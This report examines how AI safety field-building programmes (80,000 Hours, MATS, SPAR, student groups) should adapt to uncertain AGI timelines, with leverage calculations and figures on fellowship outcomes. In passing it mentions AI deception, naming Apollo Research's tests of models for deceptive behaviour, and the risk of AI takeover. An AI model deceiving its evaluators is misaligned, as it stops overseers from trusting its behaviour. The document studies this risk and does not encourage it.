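Ord also warns that the world will look very different if arrival is late. By 2035 other companies may lead, the United States will have had two more presidential elections, and AI may have put millions out of work. Long programmes should therefore avoid training people for the politics and companies of 2026. He is wary of claims that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happened for a decade. A student group that recruits on the promise of AGI in 2027 may find recruitment much harder in 2028 if AGI has not arrived.

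### Replies from people with shorter timelines

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that people should plan with a wide range of dates in mind, but he still thinks most of them should focus on early ones. The two disagree mainly about leverage. Greenblatt thinks the most persuasive objection to his view is that much of the field's work should go into improving the future if takeover is avoided, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives later. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but he is very uncertain. Forethought recommends that people who do this work plan for 2045, based on the same argument about leverage.

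Another reader of the Forethought essay thought Ord's range was too wide. By Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates at the time, transformative AI had at least a roughly even chance of arriving within ten years, which made a 20-year project unlikely to matter. Someone else pointed out that Ord's median was only two or three years later than Lifland's. That was a good answer in March, but the November forecast from Lifland and his colleagues is about ten years earlier than Ord's median.

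One commenter found the essay heartening because they were too young, or had too few resources, to contribute much if AI arrived soon. People like this are the natural audience for student programmes, and they have little reason to join a field that values only work finished within two years.

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) makes the most detailed case for favouring early dates. tlevin works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving and posts in a personal capacity. tlevin asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than treating the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. Some of these decisions come before arrival and some after.

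The example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes the student 40% more effective in each year from graduation until the end of 2036. If the only arrival date considered is the end of 2033, the degree makes no difference, because five years at 1.4 times the ordinary rate equal seven years of ordinary work. The table shows how the result changes when tlevin uses a spread of dates that Greenblatt endorsed, and then adds leverage.

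| When the decisions fall | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, the student misses the 15% of important decisions that fall before 2029, but is 40% more effective during the next 45%. That adds 18 percentage points, more than the 15 lost, so the degree is worth taking. With leverage, the student misses 44% and gains only about 17 points. The conclusion is very sensitive to the early multiplier, since anything above 1.2 would make the degree a bad choice. tlevin adapted the multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey, and writes that they may be totally wrong.

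tlevin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a degree, and is not sure that the field's present mix is far from the one these weights imply. A degree also has an advantage over research aimed at distant dates, because its holder can adapt to whatever the world looks like by then, while the researcher has to guess in advance. The same goes for training people in general.

### How leverage can reverse the choice of programme

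The fellowship and the school programme from the break-even calculation show how much leverage can matter. The fellowship brings in one entrant after a year, and the school programme brings in the equivalent of two and a half after six years. Suppose transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving in two years, a 50% chance of arriving in seven and a 25% chance of arriving in 20. These dates and probabilities are invented, as are the leverage figures except for tlevin's.

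If all work counts equally, the fellowship yields 1 unit in the two-year case, 6 in the seven-year case and 19 in the 20-year case, for a probability-weighted average of 8.0. The school programme yields 0, 2.5 and 35, for an average of 10.0. A year of direct work yields 1 in every case. If work instead has a leverage of 5 when arrival is in two years, 1 when it is in seven and 0.2 when it is in 20, the averages become 5.2 for the fellowship, 3.0 for the school programme and 1.8 for direct work. The fellowship is then clearly the better of the two programmes.

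| Leverage at 2, 7 and 20 years | Direct work | Fellowship | School programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5, 1, 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 3, 1, 1/3 (from tlevin) | 1.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The low leverage of the late date reverses the ranking. Raising the early leverage to 5 adds only one unit to the fellowship, because its entrant has just one year to work in that case, and the school programme stays ahead. Cutting the late leverage to 0.2 takes seven units from the school programme, whose entrant does most of their work in the 20-year case. So the funder choosing between these programmes should think hardest about how much an extra person would matter in twenty years.

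The answer may depend on what the recruits will do. Forethought's reasoning suggests that recruits who work on preventing takeover will have less leverage if arrival is more than ten years away. Those who work on improving a future without takeover may have more, in which case the school programme could be the better choice.

Changing the probabilities can also reverse the ranking. If all work counts equally but the three dates have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the fellowship yields 4.8 units and the school programme 4.5. Two funders who disagree about only the probabilities, or only leverage, can therefore fund different programmes.

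### The date can also move

People may be able to change the arrival date as well as guess it. Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow progress on the most capable AI systems. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called for a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. It might cap what AI systems can do, how much they may improve in a year, or how much computing power companies use to automate AI research. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause suggests that development will restart automatically.

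If a proposal like this worked, training would have more time to produce results. Suppose it delayed each of the three dates in the example by two years, with the probabilities and the leverage (5, 1 and 0.2) unchanged. The fellowship's total would rise from 5.2 to 8.8 and the school programme's from 3.0 to about 5.8, while a year of direct work would still yield 1.8. In the earliest case, now four years away, the fellow would have three years to work instead of one, but the pupils would still arrive too late because their lead time is six years.

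A funder should weight this gain by the chance that the slowdown happens. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, and that inspections or chips that report their location could help verify the agreement. But a moratorium might provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race once it ended. A slowdown could also somewhat reduce the leverage of each new entrant, because governments and companies could use the extra years to prepare.

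Direct work on slowing AI development would also make training programmes more valuable. If a few policy specialists could secure a two-year delay, every fellow who would otherwise have had one year to contribute would have three. But the specialists would have to succeed before transformative AI arrived, so this work, unlike the school programme, cannot rely on people who are still in training.

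## 80,000 Hours turns its career advice towards AGI

In March 2025 the career adviser 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into AI because its staff had come to expect AGI soon. It had ranked AI risk first since 2016, but had also covered a wide range of other problems, including pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. Its website was one of the main places where people discovered effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

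### The mood in early 2025

Seven weeks before the announcement, Lintz (2025) argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that recent events had made many AI governance plans obsolete, and probably some technical safety plans too. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said they expected AGI within three years. OpenAI had found that its models gave better answers when they ran for longer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied the method cheaply and released the result for anyone to use. OpenAI and its partners planned to invest $500 billion over four years, mostly in data centres. Donald Trump had just returned to office, but many people in AI governance had prepared for another Democratic administration.

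Lintz concluded that people should be able to explain how their work would matter within a few years, and should give much less weight to plans that needed longer. Even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could be enough to make preparing for that scenario the top priority, because it comes first and preparing for it often does little harm if AGI arrives later. Lintz favoured public communication, building a mass movement, contacts with the Trump administration and jobs at leading AI companies. Work with the EU and the UK looked less promising.

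Several readers thought Lintz had gone too far. Patrick Hoang pointed out that if AGI has only a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, a 15-year plan should lose only 25% of its value. Ord reasons the same way about his book, though higher leverage at early dates would justify a larger discount.

Others doubted the short timelines themselves. Vasco Grilo offered to bet $10,000 against them. On LessWrong, one commenter on *The Game Board has been Flipped* called the talk of short timelines an echo chamber. Another thought DeepSeek's success would slow AI development, because investors would not pay billions for models that rivals could copy. Someone replied that cheaper AI could just as well increase demand.

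The advice to work at AI companies drew the sharpest disagreement. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thought that most researchers inside the companies were by then worse placed to do research than those outside, though he thought there was still useful work to do there. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, feared that employees would adopt their employer's values, and guessed that at most one in ten would keep their original purpose. Another commenter estimated a much higher share by comparing them with people who had taken well-paid jobs to donate, but neither had data. The disagreement matters for career advisers because a recruit who drifts into capabilities work may do more harm than good, and placing people more quickly will also lead to such mistakes sooner.

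### What changed in March 2025

Niel Bowerman, chief executive of 80,000 Hours, announced the new strategy on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). The table combines his post with details his colleagues gave in the discussion below it.

| Programme | Before | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one advising | Already gave priority to people interested in AI risk | Same priority |
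| Headhunting | Some capacity | More capacity, and direct approaches to promising candidates |
| Articles | Many problems | Almost nothing new unless it helps AGI go well |
| Job board | Many problems, though never in equal numbers | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, and less searching for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate |
| Podcast | About 12 of 38 episodes in 2024 on AI | About 80% of episodes on AI over the next two years |
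| Video | Part of its public communication | More explanation of AI risk and the debates around it |

80,000 Hours stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI and cut back its work on building the effective altruism community. It invited others to fill the gap, for example with a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It kept its old articles online but made them less prominent, and it went ahead with a general career guide that was nearly ready for publication. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still fall within its focus if it would help the world get through the arrival of AGI.

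Bowerman gave three reasons for the change: AGI by 2030 was plausible, laws and norms for AI were not yet settled, and 80,000 Hours was well placed to help people act before they were. He supported the date with Metaculus forecasts, an analysis of the limits on building larger AI systems, and the views of people inside AI companies. A commenter objected that a system could meet the Metaculus criteria without being able to replace an office worker. Bowerman agreed that the Metaculus question was a mediocre proxy, and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. Staff mainly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI, but he thought strategically important abilities, such as automated AI research, might arrive before AGI in that sense.

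The web version of 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" until the end of January 2026 and now refers to AGI within the next decade. According to a footnote, the organisation considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%. It has kept the same strategy. The later date need not undermine that strategy, because career advice to people who already have useful skills can produce results within months, and a few extra years give those people longer to work.

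The shift mainly changed the subject of 80,000 Hours' work. Although headhunting brings people into jobs sooner, and Bowerman wanted the organisation to move faster and automate more of its own work, 80,000 Hours kept slow routes to influence such as books and podcasts. It also kept doing field-building instead of moving to direct work. In 2026 it still recommends field-building as a career, even to many people who could do well in research or policy.

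### Objections and answers

Many commenters regretted the loss of a careers service that covered a range of problems. One, Rockwell, would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, because no newcomer could quickly replace the trust and search rankings that 80,000 Hours had built over 13 years. Rockwell added that if transformative AI was five years away, experts on nuclear and biological risks needed to do their best work at once, whether or not they believed the forecast. Cody Fenwick, replying for the organisation on Bowerman's post, agreed that the experts' work mattered and had not ruled out a second website. But he thought the existing site failed to convey how urgent AI risk was, and that staff time was better spent fixing this.

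Another commenter argued that effective altruism needs at least one careers service that covers every cause, and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate. Somebody replied that the movement also needs a good careers service for AI immediately, and that nobody else could provide one as quickly. If both are right, the choice depends on which gap another organisation could fill sooner. Probably Good already gave general advice, though on a much smaller scale. In a separate exchange, a critic complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Koehler, who runs its website, answered that people and organisations always have to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

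A narrower focus could also reduce the number of people who end up working on AI. A co-founder of Mieux Donner, a French organisation that promotes effective giving, found 80,000 Hours while looking for general advice on doing good. He wrote that he would have skipped a site about AI, but AI later received the largest part of his donations. Another commenter, zdgroff, cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have joined without its focus on the cause they cared about most.

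Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but she hoped the new message would attract other people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. She also argued that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still achieve more. Her colleague Chana Messinger called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought it worth accepting, partly because AI no longer seems abstract to most people.

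If the audience fell by 30%, the share of readers who move into AI work would have to rise by 43% to keep the number of recruits the same. The new strategy also works better the earlier AGI comes, because someone who arrives through an interest in global poverty may take years to move into AI work. Losing that person would matter little if AGI came in 2028 but a good deal if it came in 2045.

University organisers immediately saw a drawback. One at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending members of an introductory programme to 80,000 Hours, because the members had not yet chosen a cause and the advice now led towards AI. Binksmith, replying for 80,000 Hours, suggested that organisers offer students several advisers to choose from and explain where 80,000 Hours' views differed from their group's.

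Commenters also asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI progress stalled, and Koehler conceded that it might suffer. Staff planned to express their uncertainty openly and to warn readers that a career plan that depends on fast progress is a bet. She added that slow progress would be bad for the organisation's impact but better for the world. Someone else pointed out that the organisation would gain credibility if it proved right.

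A commenter named untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broad focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. Bowerman had written that the organisation would look for signs that the strategy was wrong, but named no thresholds. Without them, staff can always find a reason to carry on. A threshold based on AI progress would also be more useful than one based on staff forecasts, which staff can push back a few years at a time without having to reconsider the plan.

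### Todd's three timelines

In April 2025, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* on the premise that AI might accelerate science and automate skilled jobs within five years. In May 2026 he published a new version of the organisation's career guide as a book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) about the book, he set out three timelines for when AI will outperform humans at most tasks. In the shortest, AGI arrives by 2029. The longest includes a plateau lasting decades, and the third falls between the two.

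Todd takes the shortest timeline seriously. On a visit to San Francisco in February, he was shocked to hear people with good forecasting records give a 10% chance that AI research would be automated within the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Even so, Todd doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. He contrasts a senior government official, who has influence to use now, with a new graduate, who has little yet but may have much more in ten years.

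A simple calculation shows when building skills first is worthwhile. Suppose that without training, the graduate and the official each achieve 1 unit a year, measured on their own scale, and that two years of training double what the graduate achieves in each later year but add only 10% to what the official achieves. These numbers and the three dates are invented.

| Years until AGI | Either starts now | Graduate trains first | Official trains first |
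|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 46 | 25.3 |

Training increases the graduate's total output before AGI if AGI is more than four years away, and the official's only if it is more than 22 years away. In general, d years of training that multiply later output by k break even after kd/(k − 1) years.

Including leverage does not easily change the graduate's choice to train first. With equal probabilities for the three dates and leverage of 5, 1 and 0.2, training first yields an average of 10.4 and starting now yields 9.3. If the three-year date has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, starting now yields 10.8 and training first yields 10.3. A graduate therefore needs to be quite confident of an early date before giving up a training course this good, while the official should start now in either case.

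People can often do both. Todd says that someone without a background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy work on AI risk within a couple of months, and these jobs also teach skills. On the shortest timeline, such moves are among the few that still have time to make a difference. If AI progress stalls for decades, the usual advice to build rare skills early in a career applies again, and it also matters whether those skills are useful in other fields. Field-building, for instance, teaches people to manage and to start organisations, but 80,000 Hours warns that experience in it counts for less outside AI safety than experience in research or policy.

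Todd advises people to choose which skills to build by starting from what is valuable now, then allowing for what AI will change. He would not tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because consultants earn so much more that it might take a long time for plumbers to overtake them. He would suggest looking for office work that is harder for AI to do, such as managing people or handling messy problems. He says radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so automating that might make them only 20 or 30% more productive, and hospitals may respond by hiring more of them. He expects people to keep moving to whatever is most valuable at the time.

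In another interview, SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd recommends an "ABZ" plan for this kind of uncertainty. Plan A is the option a person most wants to try, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a fallback if everything goes wrong. The graduate could make plan A a job in AI policy and plan B a master's degree, then switch to plan B if no job offer comes within six months.

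### What is known of the results

The published figures describe 80,000 Hours' reach, not the effect of its new strategy. According to the publisher's biography *Benjamin Todd* (Penguin Random House), the organisation has more than fifty staff and four million readers a year, and its advice has led thousands of people to change career. The biography does not separate career changes made before March 2025 from later ones, or moves into AI from moves into other work. It is also weak evidence because it was written to sell a book.

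No outcome data isolate the effect of 80,000 Hours' new strategy. Even a large rise in applications for advice would be hard to attribute to it, because public interest in AI was growing and the fellowships were expanding at the same time. Many people in AI safety who name 80,000 Hours as an influence first read it years before the strategy changed.

A useful test would track people who applied for advice before and after the change, including those 80,000 Hours turned away, and record how many were working on AI risk a year later. It would also need to count people who no longer applied because the site had become too narrow for them. Someone who changed plans in spring 2025 has had time to take a course, finish a fellowship and find a job, so the first results could already be available.

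## MATS and the research fellowships

Few research fellowships publish what their participants go on to do. MATS does, so most of the evidence on how well fellowships work comes from one programme. MATS is also one of the most prestigious, so its fellows may find jobs more easily than people from other programmes.

### From a student project to three cohorts a year

Full-time students at Stanford started MATS in late 2021. The name first stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The pilot had five participants, all from the first run of the introductory course that later became BlueDot Impact's. One of them was Ryan Kidd, who had studied for a doctorate in physics in Australia. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that they did research projects of about two months after a six-week first stage. Kidd then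 sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to join the team. He has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022.

According to MATS, its fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. By summer 2026 a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) announced a move to three cohorts a year. If cohorts stay the same size, that would mean about 360 fellows a year.

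MATS took more than four years to grow from five participants to 120. A fellowship founded today might grow faster, because there are more funders and applicants than in 2021, but it would probably still start small. If transformative AI may be three years away, a funder is likely to create more places sooner by expanding an existing programme.

### How a cohort works

An unsigned analysis from May 2026, which appears to use internal data from MATS (2026), describes selection for the summer cohort. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the others on their research, technical and soft skills. About 600 of them then applied to particular streams, in which one or more mentors supervise related projects. Each stream ranked its own applicants, so selection and matching with mentors happened together. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly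 one for every 18 applicants, and put another 63 on a waiting list. In summer 2022 it had accepted one applicant in three.

The same analysis suggests that luck plays a large part in who gets in. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of this weak prediction is unavoidable, because mentors rate only people who were admitted, and differences within such a narrow group are hard to predict. Even so, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts.

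*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that fellowships send applicants they narrowly reject straight to the interview stage of another programme. This would take little effort, and it could spare a good applicant a wait of four months or more for the next cohort.

Fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the first few weeks. They also meet a research manager, who gives feedback on plans and helps when a project stalls. In the summer programme, fellows write a research plan, present a poster at a symposium at the end, and can then apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months (MATS, 2026). Reviewers assess the plan and poster without knowing whose work they are, and the mentor has to endorse the application. About 75% of fellows continue into the extension.

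Applications for the summer cohort closed on 18 January, and the 12-week research phase ran from June to August, so an applicant could be looking for a job about seven months after applying. For the autumn cohort, applications closed on 7 June and the ten-week programme ends on 4 December, just under six months later. A fellow who takes the extension may not start a permanent job until 12 to 18 months after applying, but is doing research for most of that time.

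In the autumn cohort, each fellow receives a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing power, or about $30,000 over ten weeks. The full cost is higher, since MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel, offices and staff. The figure that matters to a funder is the cost per additional researcher, meaning one who would not otherwise have entered the field. If one fellow in five fits that description, the stipend and computing alone come to about $150,000 per additional researcher.

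### What alumni do afterwards

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded organisations in the field that are still active. One of these is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Surveys of alumni tend to flatter a programme, because people whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer. MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, when the programme had supported about 450 people. An unsigned write-up of the results, apparently also based on data from MATS (2026), warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and advises treating the results as an upper bound. If, for example, 90% of respondents worked in AI safety but only 60% of non-respondents did, the true share among all 450 would be 68%.

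The definition of AI safety work matters too. MATS found that 61% of the people who took its extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates and 17% had no job yet. These percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people, in which case one person changes each figure by nearly six points. They still show that "working on AI safety" often means studying or working on a temporary grant.

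Even a perfect count would not measure MATS's effect, because the programme selects people who are good at research and already want to work on AI safety, many of whom would have entered the field without it. In a 2023 response to critics, MATS wrote that its outreach and selection aimed at people motivated by catastrophic risk, most of whom came from communities already concerned with AI safety.

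Kidd describes the alternative as junior researchers moving to a research hub with a grant and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. Some would still find a mentor, perhaps a year later. Saving that year matters more if transformative AI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives in 2050, because it is a larger share of the time they have to work before then.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in a testimonial published by MATS that the company would almost certainly not exist without the programme. He had begun safety research on a grant before he joined in early 2023, but during the fellowship he concluded that deception by AI systems was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. He started Apollo soon afterwards. Founders like him may account for much of the programme's effect, but they would barely show up in an average over all alumni.

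Comparing fellows with people on the waiting list would be a better way to measure the effect. The 63 people on the list for summer 2026 came close to getting an offer, and the selection process is too imprecise for them to differ much from the last few people who got one. If 80% of fellows and 60% of the waiting list were working on AI safety two years later, MATS could reasonably claim to have raised the share by about 20 percentage points, after allowing for people on the list who got a place later or joined another fellowship. Kidd agrees that an independent evaluation would be better than one by MATS or its funders, but he thinks it would be hard to staff, because an evaluator needs to understand AI safety strategy and grantmakers already struggle to hire such people.

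### Other fellowships and the number of places

SPAR, a mentoring programme run by Kairos, is cheaper to run. Participants work remotely, can do so part-time, and receive no stipend. This makes it easier to expand, and one recent round accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS at the time. A MATS staff member would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less impact on research, but also pointed out that nobody has compared the programmes' outcomes over time. The two also serve different people. Someone with a job or a degree to finish can try safety research through SPAR without quitting, then apply to a full-time fellowship.

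The Astra Fellowship, run by the research centre Constellation in Berkeley, is more similar to MATS. The two programmes have different admission criteria, so someone rejected by one may suit the other. Astra had a track for field-builders before MATS did. MATS added one for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Another 15 to 20 programmes prepare people for policy work and probably produce several hundred graduates a year. Chris Clay's tally of alumni from several technical and governance programmes suggests that about 80% stay in the field, though he questions the number's reliability. The share is probably lower for short or remote programmes.

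The field seems unlikely to have jobs for 80% of this year's graduates. If AI safety employs 1,000 to 3,000 people and grows by 20 to 40% a year, it adds 200 to 1,200 jobs a year, while 80% of 2,000 graduates is 1,600 people. Some graduates are counted twice because they take more than one fellowship, and others replace people who leave. Many will go into independent research or doctoral study, as the MATS extension group did. Still, unless hiring speeds up considerably, the fellowships are training more people than employers can take on.

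Junior people have the hardest time getting hired. MATS interviewed funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits and government bodies about hiring, and found that a shortage of supervisors makes these organizations very selective. A fellowship that helps its graduates work independently therefore does more for the field than one that only produces more applicants.

### Why fellowships suit short timelines

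A fellowship has one of the shortest lead times in field-building because it takes people who already have most of the skills they need. In 2023 the typical MATS fellow was a master's or doctoral student in computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Fellows also do useful work before they graduate. By January 2026 more than 500 of them had co-authored over 160 papers. Three quarters of the fellows in the 2024 extension had published something, counting forum posts and code.

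A fellowship mainly takes up the mentor's time, which the fellows' later work can make up for. In an invented example, a mentor spends two days a week for ten weeks on three fellows, or about a twelfth of a working year. If one fellow in five enters the field only because of the fellowship, and each such entrant does half as much work as the mentor would, the three fellows add on average 0.3 of a mentor's output a year. They make up the lost time about three and a half months after they start work. That is under ten months from application, including the six months between application and the end of the programme. If only one fellow in 20 enters because of the fellowship, it takes about 20 months from application.

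The calculation leaves out the supervision fellows need in their first jobs, but it suggests that mentoring is worthwhile for most researchers unless they expect transformative AI within a year or two.

The quality of mentors seems to limit growth more than their number does. MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 cohort. It also uses many more mentors than it used to, with nearly one per fellow in 2026 compared with one for every three fellows in winter 2023–24. Fellowships could add places quickly by lowering the bar for mentors, but they might then produce more graduates who still need close supervision. Some fellowships already leave places empty because they can't find enough applicants they consider qualified.

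People disagree about whether the quality of fellows has already fallen. In one online exchange, a critic claimed that half of the people finishing MATS could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone from MATS disagreed, replying that technical ability had risen in every cohort, as measured by mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. The unsigned analysis of selection gives neither side much support. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and coding scores did not predict those ratings. The two sides may also want different skills. The critic cares about strategic judgement, while many mentors want someone who can run machine-learning experiments, which AI is beginning to do.

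A short programme also favours research that produces results quickly. Fellows are competing for the extension and then for jobs, so they have good reason to choose a project that will produce results by the end. One mentor thought most of the projects at a MATS poster session were shallow, though he accepted that three months was too little time for deep scientific work. He picked people for his own stream who would be happy to spend the whole period thinking. A quick experiment on a current model may be what the field needs most if transformative AI is close, but if it is 15 years away, the habits that fellows learn in those three months matter more than the experiment.

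MATS accepted this trade-off early. Since summer 2022 it has tried to have as many people working on AI safety in parallel as good mentoring allows. In a comment on its 2023 reply to critics, MATS wrote that if timelines were long, it would be wiser to do research more carefully and in sequence, because growing a field quickly is risky.

### Do fellowships speed up capabilities work?

The most serious objection is that fellowships train people for AI companies. Some graduates will do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. If their work brings transformative AI forward, every other programme will have less time.

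In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter answered this with made-up numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a fellowship that sends 500 people into each field lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered an even split a very pessimistic assumption for MATS.

But the ratio is too easy a test. Under these assumptions, a programme improves it whenever more than one graduate in 11 goes into safety. If 100 graduates went into safety and 900 into capabilities, the ratio would still fall slightly, to 9.9 to one, but few people would want to fund such a programme. A programme's value depends on how much harm one more capabilities researcher does compared with the good done by one more safety researcher.

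In 2023 MATS estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked in areas such as image generation that have little to do with the risk, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. In the 2026 discussion, a reply on MATS's behalf suggested that one new safety researcher might offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten was not a crazy figure. It also reported that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. On these numbers the programme does far more good than harm, and it would do net harm only if each capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher did good.

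Nobody has measured any of these exchange rates, and the eight-to-one split includes alumni who would have done the same work anyway. The table uses invented assumptions to show how much this could change the result for 100 alumni, of whom 80 work on safety, ten on capabilities and ten on something else.

| What alumni would have done without the programme | Safety researchers added | Capabilities researchers added | Ratio |
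|---|---|---|---|
| None would have done either kind of work | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| 60 of the 80 would have done safety work anyway, and five of the ten capabilities work | 20 | 5 | 4 to 1 |
| 60 of the 80 would have done safety work anyway, and none of the ten capabilities work | 20 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| 60 of the 80 would have done safety work anyway, and so would all of the ten | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |

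The last case is the most worrying, because the programme would draw people out of safety work. The second seems the most plausible for MATS, which believes that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. It also pays them much less than an industry internship would, partly to put off people who mainly want a career in industry. Even in the last case, the programme does more good than harm if a typical safety researcher helps more than a typical capabilities researcher hurts.

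Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks the incentives people face are a better guide than their job titles. He asks whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. By this test, a safety researcher at an AI company might have the wrong incentives. Another commenter said that research that makes today's models reliable also makes them more useful and easier to sell, and may not help to control much more capable ones.

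According to one forum commenter, 27% of MATS alumni worked at AI companies. Counting all of them as capabilities researchers would reduce the eight-to-one split to between 2.3 to one and 1.4 to one, depending on how many of the alumni in capabilities jobs the 27% already included. That assumption is very harsh, since it treats every safety team as useless or worse, but it shows that the favourable ratio depends heavily on what people think of safety work inside the companies. Someone who had tallied fellowship alumni reported that a much smaller share, about 4.5% or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which is the least disputed part of the problem.

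Averages may also miss the largest effects. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that field-building had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if these count, it has probably done more harm than good. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly must also count benefits broadly, including a community that had warned about AI for years and that people now turn to for advice. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that the net effect was still negative.

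A grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was more optimistic. She doubted that the companies had arrived early enough to leave society much less time to prepare, and thought that a world without the movement would face the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expected new programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier efforts might have, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons. This is a good argument about the typical graduate, who would be one more employee in a very large industry, but it is less reassuring about the occasional graduate who starts a company. Habryka's test seems more useful than a count of job titles, because a fellowship can act on it by choosing different mentors and introducing its fellows to different employers.

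### Two ways to get more research done

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, sees MATS and Redwood as two approaches to increasing the amount of technical safety research. Redwood employs researchers and directs their work, while MATS finds newcomers and places them with mentors elsewhere. He finds it very unclear which has worked better, but considers MATS at least competitive and says it has helped produce a huge amount of research that he is glad exists. He thinks anyone who followed a rule against working on MATS in its early days would have made a mistake.

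This praise is informed but not independent, because Redwood has used MATS to find staff. Adam Kaufman, for example, met Shlegeris at a retreat for Harvard's student group, did MATS at Redwood, and then took time off from university to stay on as a researcher. MATS makes it easier for Redwood to hire people like him, and it depends on researchers at places like Redwood to mentor them.

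## University groups, school outreach and Coefficient Giving's survey of careers

Student groups and school programmes reach people years before most of them can take a job, so short timelines should hurt them more than other kinds of field-building. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, from early 2025, lists advice on how student groups could adapt. Most of the ideas came from a three-day workshop for people who run such groups. The reasoning was that once AI can do 99% of the jobs people now do fully remotely, it will also do the safety research and make human researchers largely obsolete, so field-building is "on a deadline".

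The post quoted Kokotajlo's estimate of a 38% chance that AI would reach this level by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2027. It advised groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could do important work within two or three years. It suggested that students with technical skills who needed longer could turn to AI governance, where they would have less to learn before they could contribute. It also advised organisers who did good research not to give up research time to run more events. But it recommended that every group train a successor, since timelines might turn out longer and handing over a group is much easier than reviving one.

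One reader thought the post exaggerated the advantage of graduate students. The reader said that people with little experience had often produced some of the best safety work, and that undergraduates would often be the better choice if the aim was a large contribution within two years. Graduation dates give this some support. In January 2025, a second-year student on a four-year degree was about two years and four months from graduating, so only first-years would still be studying three years later.

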